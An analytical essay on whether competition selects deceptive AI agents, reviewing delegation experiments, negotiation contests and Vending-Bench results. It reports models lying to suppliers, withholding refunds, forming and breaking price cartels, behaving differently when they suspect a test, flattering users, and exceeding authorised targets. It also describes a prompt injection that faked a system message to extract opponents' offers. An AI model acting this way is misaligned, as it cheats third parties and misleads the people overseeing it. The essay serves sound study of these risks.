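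Warnings helped if they were specific enough. Köbis and colleagues tested a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a prohibition on misreporting. They put each one either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's message. In the die-roll task, only the prohibition at the end of the user's message made all four models mostly honest. A platform could add such a line automatically, but it would need to know in advance which kind of cheating to forbid.

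The most direct evidence about selection comes from a supplementary experiment in which people chose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A reputation for cheating therefore helped an agent get chosen, because the people choosing stood to gain from the cheating.

Human agents have faced the same kind of selection. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose an agent to decide how much to give away on their behalf. They tended to pick the agents who gave least, and donations fell. The paper also cites a finding by Cohn and colleagues that people cheat about three times as much when they deal with a machine instead of another person.

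Its own result, however, was that delegating to artificial agents made behaviour more cooperative in a game where everyone risks losing their money if the group contributes too little. The results may differ because of who loses money. A die-roll cheat takes a few cents from the experimenters, whereas someone who delegates to a selfish agent in the group game risks losing everything along with the other players.

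### How much one sentence changes

An instruction can make a model defect without mentioning exploitation. The five models that Pal and colleagues tested mostly cooperated by default. Even when the models were told that the game would end after ten rounds, all except GPT-5 cooperated in every round, although the other player could not have retaliated against a defection in the last one.

The researchers then added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to defecting always, or almost always. The original prompt already stated that the models' reward was the total number of points they collected, so the added sentence gave no new information about the game. It still changed the three models' behavior far more than replacing one of them with another would have under the original prompt.

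The choice of model still mattered a little. Given the same sentence, Llama 3.3 cooperated until its opponent defected, and GPT-5 mostly repeated moves that had worked well. When the researchers instead asked the models to outscore the other agent, GPT-5 also defected constantly, leaving Llama as the only exception.

Constant defection is a poor way to maximise points in a long game, especially against another agent with the same instruction. A principal who gave that instruction out of ordinary self-interest, without wanting to harm anybody, could therefore end up with a ruthless agent that also earns fewer points.

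The instruction to maximise may not have such a strong effect everywhere. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave their models a similar instruction, but the models still cooperated on most moves in most tournaments. Those models wrote out a reason before each move and could see the whole match so far, while Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter with no explanation and described only the previous round. A model that has the chance to consider what happens after a defection may be less likely to treat "maximise" as "defect".

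### Employees who didn't notice a worse deal

Even a principal who cares how an agent bargains may not be able to judge it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models traded on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then bargained in an office chat channel without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

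Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

In the mixed markets, people whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

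The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Participants could compare their results from all four markets side by side, which a real customer could not do.

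People who can't tell whether they got a good deal won't avoid agents that out-bargain them, but they also have little reason to switch to a better bargainer of their own. Selection for bargaining power is therefore probably weak among ordinary consumers. It could be much stronger among large companies, which can compare average prices over thousands of deals. Anthropic estimated its price differences from 782 transactions. A company that made 100,000 purchases with an advantage of $2.45 each would save $245,000.

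Opus may simply have bargained more skilfully, and Anthropic did not report that it gained by deceiving anyone, so its advantage isn't evidence that ruthlessness works. Anthropic also compared participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining with those who hadn't. Sellers who had asked for it got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell, and buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less.

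These estimates are imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from aggression. The traders were also colleagues who had volunteered, and one asked Claude to be nice because the others were coworkers. Aggression might help or hurt more in a market of strangers.

### Warmth wins deals and dominance wins better terms

Instructions made a clearer difference in a much larger contest. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people wrote prompts for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other 180,098 times. The agents negotiated the price of a chair, the terms of a rental contract and a job offer. Many participants expected a ruthless agent to do best, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

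GPT-4.5 scored each prompt for warmth (instructions to be friendly and understand the other side's needs) and for dominance (instructions to be forceful and press the agent's own interests). A prompt could score high on both.

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though they got slightly worse terms in the rental and job negotiations. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they failed to reach one more often. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose author told it to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness, got little because its counterparts kept walking away.

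Which agent looks better therefore depends on what its owner measures. Suppose a warm agent closes nine deals in ten and gains $10 from each, while a dominant agent closes six in ten and gains $13 from each. The warm agent averages $9 per negotiation and the dominant one $7.80. But failed negotiations leave no contract, so an owner who reviews only signed contracts will see that the dominant agent gains $3 more per deal and keep that one.

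The dominant agent could also be the better choice if a failed negotiation has almost no consequences. If the agent can immediately try another supplier, it will gain $13 after an average of 1.7 attempts. The freedom to find new partners, which protects cooperative agents from cheats, can also help a tough bargainer.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating however badly it is treated. This is a serious limitation for commercial use. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan, and a small supplier may not be able to walk away from a customer that large.

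A charming agent can still be dishonest or exploitative, and its victims may never realise it. One successful prompt, "Therapist 2.0", told the agent to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned by listening to get "every drop of value" from the deal.

Another agent, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message so that the model reading it treats them as instructions. It sent its opponents a fake system message that asked them to list their offers from opening to final and assured them that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answers. It then used their answers to bargain, and was among the best at claiming value for itself.

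Very poor ratings from its opponents put the agent in the bottom 12% for satisfaction. This lowered its rank in the competition because Vaccaro and colleagues counted the other side's satisfaction, which a company's purchasing department might not do. An earlier version of the paper noted that the prompt's author reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation tools to large corporations.

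Warmth is correlated with success but may not cause it, since people who write warm prompts may also write better ones in other ways. The negotiations were also all one-off. In repeated dealings, counterparts would have time to punish a trick like Inject+Voss's if they discovered it.

### Buying agents that take the first offer

A seller's agent may win business for reasons that have little to do with how warm or tough it is. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft, in which buyers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, ask about prices and services, and pay for one of the offers they receive. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase counted as a success only if it met all of the customer's requirements, and the customer's benefit was the value of meeting the need minus the price.

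Buying agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast sellers, but one of its results shows a smaller gap. When choosing contractors, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Even that advantage would give a business a strong reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better service.

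Like base fitness, this bias toward the first offer reduces any advantage from cheating. But it also weakens the buyer's freedom to choose, because an agent that accepts the first offer never compares it with offers from slower sellers, who may be cheaper or more honest.

Giving the agents more choice didn't solve the problem. Most contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. When the initial search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4.3% with GPT-4o.

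The researchers also let some businesses add fake awards, invented customer reviews, false warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, and prompt injections to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and prompt injections often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

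Whether lying wins customers depends partly on which models the customers use. El and Zou's simulated audiences left it unclear whether deception itself sold products, but here the researchers deliberately changed the descriptions and could see how payments changed. Customers with weaker models are the most profitable targets, and if Project Deal is any guide, they may also not notice what their choice of model costs them.

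The businesses in this market couldn't learn from experience, and the experiments had no refunds or reviews. The results therefore show how much a first lie can gain, but not how long a lying business would last.

### Why firms keep or drop their agents

None of these experiments included firms deciding which agents to renew. MIT Sloan reports that large companies use negotiating agents at scale, but doesn't say why they chose those agents or how harshly the agents bargain. In Project Deal, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service, which shows interest in delegating in general but not whether they preferred gentle or ruthless agents.

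A survey could measure selection for ruthlessness only if it recorded both how an agent treats the other party in a deal and whether its owner keeps using it. If firms dropped profitable agents for misleading suppliers, that would support Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding, whereas dropping honest agents for missing savings targets would support Hendrycks.

### Making principals answer for their agents

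When principals benefit from cheating, someone else has to give them a reason to stop it. One way is to make them legally responsible for what their agents do. Anthropic writes that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Existing law can still apply to the companies behind the software. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental pricing algorithm that engaged in unlawful price-fixing, and a content-generation tool that drew sanctions for producing false claims in reviews.

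The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has likewise sued Amazon over a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie. According to the summary of the complaint in *新江湖演义* (观潮Guanchao, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI agents, the algorithm predicted whether other retailers would follow a price increase and raised prices when they were likely to. The FTC puts the extra profit at more than $1 billion. These are allegations, not court findings, but the case illustrates the principle of suing the company that profits from the software.

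Penalties, like the stakes that agents might deposit before a job, have to be larger the less often anyone detects the cheating. Detection could be very rare when each victim loses a few dollars and believes the deal was fair.

A law that punished only people who ordered a specific lie would miss most of those who set the dial towards profit in the die-roll experiment. Holding owners responsible for the outcome, whatever instructions they gave, would remove the advantage of being vague. It could also penalise careful owners for an agent's honest mistakes, so they would need a way to show that they had taken reasonable precautions.

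Outside auditors could help with both problems. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. Auditors could read an agent's instructions and a sample of its conversations, then compare its claims with the facts. They could also have the agent negotiate with test counterparts, much as Anthropic repeated the same market with different models. These checks could reveal a pattern of small deceptions that no individual victim would have reason to investigate.

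An audit would need to cover how the agent treats other people as well as how it serves its owner. An auditor who checked only for overspending and unauthorised purchases could approve an agent like Inject+Voss, because its trick cost its owner nothing.

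## Whether retraining by developers reverses the selection of ruthless models

Principals and auditors deal with agents one at a time, but a developer can change the behaviour of every customer's agent by releasing a new model. The best public record of such changes comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that has put successive models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that the startup's main business is testing models for their developers before release. Later Claude models no longer showed some of the worst conduct of earlier ones, but other kinds persisted or came back. The evidence that cheating made the models successful is surprisingly weak.

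### One machine, or several on the same site

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo test, in which a model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds wholesalers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and answers complaints. The site costs $2 a day, and the test ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. In the prompt, the model is told to maximise profit and that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. In some of the 2026 tests, models were also told to do whatever it takes.

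In the Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay each other, but each model's score is its own balance. They can also report a rival to management. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every such report in July 2026 got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing happened.

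A model in the solo test can lie to suppliers and ignore customers, but it has no rivals to form a cartel with. TechRepublic mistakenly attributes Claude Opus 5's record average of $11,182 to competitive operation, but that figure comes from the solo leaderboard. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the July Arena with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

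### How successive Claude models behaved

| Model | Month (2026) | Average solo balance | Conduct across both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, withheld refunds, organised a price cartel |
| Opus 4.7 | April | $10,937 | Much the same |
| Opus 4.8 | May | Below $7,343 | Some price-fixing, no deception found |
| Fable 5 | June | Below $7,343 | Lied to a supplier, started cartels |
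| Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, ignored refund requests, colluded in all six Arena games |
| Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected all collusion |

(Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are missing from the solo leaderboard's top ten, where tenth place stood at $7,343.)

Opus 4.6 set a solo record, well above the $5,478 of the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* notes that it did so partly by deceiving suppliers and lying to a customer about a refund. The fan site Claude World reports that the model got 40% off from one supplier after saying it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had also bought from competitors. In its review of the year, the model listed unpaid refunds among its successes. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*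 reports that in the Arena the model recruited all three rivals into a cartel that fixed the price of water at $3.

Opus 4.8 seemed to be a correction, though perhaps a shallow one. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception, only price-fixing, and less of it than before. But the older Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude on ethical grounds, whereas Opus 4.8 seemed to decline bad actions mostly to avoid the consequences. A model that behaves well for that reason would presumably behave worse where a penalty seemed unlikely.

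Deception returned twelve days later with Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to start any price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The model called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered passing it off as market stabilisation. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. That gap is only suggestive, because two models equally prone to collude would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also belongs to a separate line of models, which Anthropic must have been developing alongside Opus 4.8, so its conduct probably did not result from the company undoing a correction that had hurt sales.

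The July Arena was more treacherous. Every agent paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a lone seller at $2.14 could take nearly all of them and make about 64 cents of profit per bottle sold on the site. Three sellers at $2.15 would share the customers and average about 22 cents each.

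Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but didn't report it. It rejected one price floor because the floor might violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, yet proposed that the three divide the products among themselves. It also offered a truce while planning to keep undercutting on its most profitable items. TechFeed counts 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that two months later Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. It still invented price histories. In one email it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. The researchers count a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or its reasoning shows that it made the number up,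 so this was not a memory error.

### How much the cheating was worth

Refusing refunds saved very little money. Across six Arena runs, Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54 and GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655, but Sol still won. The difference is about $108 a run, or 1.5% of a final balance of $7,000. Opus 4.6 estimated that it had saved "hundreds of dollars" by not paying refunds, which is a small part of its $2,539 lead over Gemini 3 Pro.

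Lying to suppliers probably paid better. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 a soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. The lie saved 26% on every can if the truth would have got no discount, but a persistent, honest buyer might have got some of that discount anyway. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, has the highest solo average of any model, at $15,515.

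GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with mostly clean tactics, but only in the Arena. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicised that result in April 2026. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers and refunded every customer, while Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid no refunds. GPT-5.5 did take part in some price cartels in the April tests, although it accepted none in the later runs with Fable 5. In the solo test, Opus 4.7 averaged 45% more than GPT-5.5 ($10,937 against $7,524).

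Other Arena results show no consistent link between conduct and earnings. Opus 4.8 lost to the more deceptive Opus 4.7 in May, then beat the more deceptive Fable 5 in June. In September GPT-6 Sol became the first GPT model the researchers had seen lie to suppliers, and it won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Grok misbehaved in more ways than the other two and came last on average, $164 behind Opus. Models differ so much in general business ability that these differences could easily hide a moderate effect of cheating, whether it raises or lowers earnings.

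Comparing successive Claude models has the same problem. Most of Opus 4.8's mistakes look like incompetence, so its new honesty may not explain why it earned less. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It left its machine mostly empty and kept the price of Coke high after it had stopped selling. It also did much better when the researchers lowered its reasoning effort, probably because it then filled its memory less often.

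Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. This difference could come from honesty, since Opus 4.7 invented quotes that may have helped it bargain. Training for good conduct might also make a model too trusting of strangers, which would explain some of the scams. The results can't separate these effects from a general loss of bargaining skill.

Refusing to collude can't explain why Opus 5.5 had a lower solo average than Opus 5, because a model in the solo test has nobody to collude with. The difference was $1,947, which is smaller than the margin of ±$2,094 that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5. Most of these averages are based on five or six runs, and Opus 5's "record" beat Opus 4.7 by only $245.

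The conditions strongly favoured cheating. The prompt set making money as the only goal, refused customers had no recourse, and the management ignored every complaint. Astra, an honest model, nevertheless leads the solo test, so a model can do well without being ruthless even under these conditions. Nobody has tested whether Astra would have earned more by lying.

Several models also knew or suspected that the business wasn't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Fable 5.2 remembered reading the paper about the test. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and ranked 12th.

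A model that suspects it is being tested might cheat because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or behave well because it thinks an examiner is watching, so its good and bad conduct are equally hard to interpret. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, argues that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business, so an agent that cheats only in simulations isn't necessarily safe.

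### Removing a trait that users rewarded

A developer can remove a trait even if it makes a model popular. The clearest example is flattery. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised users excessively and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In early May, OpenAI explained how selection had favoured flattery. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The new version scored well in standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers and released it. The company later promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release.

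In Price equation terms, users' ratings increased the trait through selection, and OpenAI then removed it from the copies. The correction took days, while selfish setups took many generations to take over in the 512-user simulation. But OpenAI failed to anticipate the problem before the release and corrected it only after a public outcry.

Demand for the old behaviour continued after the update. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company gave paying subscribers the old model back within days. It also made GPT-5 warmer. This shows how quickly customers can push a developer to reconsider, although users missed more about GPT-4o than its flattery.

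Ruthlessness towards third parties is harder to catch through user feedback. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery and post examples. A supplier that lowers its price because of an invented quote may never learn that the quote was fake, and the customer who benefits has no reason to give a thumbs-down. The developer therefore has to look for such behaviour deliberately.

Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model, that it was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others in a multi-agent test that told it to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly. Anthropic still released the model and advised customers to be careful with prompts of that kind. This leaves much of the correction to principals, many of whom want a model that pursues their goal single-mindedly.

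When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. News of the July Arena findings came days later. TechFeed points out that both findings can be true because Anthropic's audit and the Arena put models in different situations. The Arena combines a profit motive, rivals and weak supervision. A developer that trains against what its own audit detects could therefore improve its audit scores every time and still miss how the model behaves in a market.

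*Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in an audit of roughly 2,000 scenarios. This time the Arena results partly matched the audit, since cartels no longer appeared. Anthropic may have trained against collusion specifically, or the change may be a by-product of broader training.

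OpenAI has described a more direct response to bad behaviour. After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But the cheaper GPT-6 Sol then started lying to suppliers, so a developer that corrects a fault in one model can still release another model with a different fault.

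### When honesty costs market share

Hendrycks's argument implies that a developer would have to drop any correction that made its agents less competitive, or lose customers to a rival. The seriousness of this problem depends on how much less competitive the correction makes the agents.

Suppose two developers split a market equally, customers move towards the higher-earning agent by the proportional rule, and one developer makes its agent honest. If honesty lowers that agent's earnings by 1.5%, about what refunds cost in the July Arena, the honest developer still has 46% of the market after ten rounds of selection. If honesty lowers them by 17%, the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in the solo test, the honest developer has 13%. The 17% is only an example of an expensive correction, because Opus 5.5 still lied and honesty therefore can't explain the whole gap.

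Ten rounds could pass quickly. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Opus 4.8 only 42 days after Opus 4.7, and Opus 5.5 60 days after Opus 5. Short intervals between releases speed up competition, but they also let developers fix faults sooner.

Customers also complain when models are too cautious. Maier notes that users of Anthropic's coding tool filed 35 reports of unwarranted refusals in April 2026, more than in any earlier month on record. Those complaints were about programming, but a purchasing manager might be just as annoyed by an agent that declined to bluff. If developers hear mostly from the people who pay for agents, and never from the suppliers on the other side, the feedback will be one-sided.

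Price can matter as much as conduct when a business chooses a model. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with the honest GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so Astra's lead of $1,087 over Sol shrinks to $381 after fees. A business with little money to spend up front might well choose Sol. Lying would then spread because it came with the cheaper model, much as wrong answers spread in the simulated market that rewarded short answers.

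However, competition sometimes rewards developers whose models behave more honestly. Sources describes Altman using the GPT-5.5 result to mock Anthropic, which suggests that OpenAI saw commercial value in looking more honest than its rival. A large company might also prefer an honest agent, since it could be sued over one that fixes prices. Developers have this incentive only for conduct that outsiders test and publicise, and it is weaker when the buyer wants the benefits of cheating and expects not to be caught.

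### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o because the model ran on its own servers. A developer can't recall published weights, and anyone who has them can train the old behaviour back in. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the safety training from Meta's model with one graphics processor and less than $200, and the model then rarely refused harmful requests. Teaching a model to exaggerate a competing quote is probably even easier, because several of the best models do it without extra training.

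Many customers wouldn't need to retrain a model, because a one-sentence instruction to exploit others worked on all five models that Pal and colleagues tested. Open weights matter mainly if developers get their models to refuse such instructions.

A customer who switches to an open model for this purpose usually gives up some ability. Andon Labs estimates that the best Chinese models, many of which have public weights, lag about 111 days behind the best Western ones on the solo test. China's GLM-5.2 averaged $8,314, more than Opus 4.6 had earned in February but only slightly more than half of Astra's average. Ruthless retraining would have to raise GLM's earnings by 87% to match Astra's. None of the tricks in the vending tests came close to adding that much. The gap would matter less to a customer who can't afford Astra, or for simpler jobs that both models do well.

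People other than the developer can also correct a model if its weights are public. A marketplace could train an open model to refuse collusion and require its sellers to use that version. But it would have to verify which version each seller was running, and a seller that wanted to cheat could train the refusals away.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Researchers could measure the cost of honesty fairly easily by running a single model many times in the Arena, with half of the copies told to make no false claims, join no price agreements and pay every valid refund. Both halves would have the same abilities, so any consistent gap in earnings would come from the rules or from how the model handles them. At Opus 5.5's solo cost of $476 a run, a hundred runs would cost about $48,000, which is trivial for a large developer. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with suppliers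 who check quotes and a management that fines cartels, to see how much of the gap depends on weak enforcement.

Training may affect a model differently from a prompt, so a developer could also train two versions from the same starting point, only one of them to be honest with third parties. If the honest version fell for more scams than the other, some of Opus 4.8's losses would look like a side effect of correction. If it bargained just as well apart from not lying, those losses would look like an unrelated fault.

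Real businesses can't yet supply this evidence. In early December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* introduced a test in which models start businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses for 77 hours with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. Astra ranked first with no sales and an average loss of $89. The rules also required easy refunds and banned unsolicited messages, so the ranking mostly shows which model wasted the least money.

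Even a precise estimate of the cost would not show whether developers are willing to bear it. Finding out would require tracking the same behaviours over several releases, using tests the developers haven't seen, and recording which customers leave. If foresight is the stronger force, lies to suppliers should become rarer even when they are profitable, and should stay rare after a less scrupulous rival gains customers. If competition is stronger, developers should keep the cheap corrections and drop the expensive ones. Opus 5.5 fits neither prediction well. It gave up cartels and kept telling suppliers profitable lies, but it also kept refusing refunds, which would have been one of the cheapest habits to correct.
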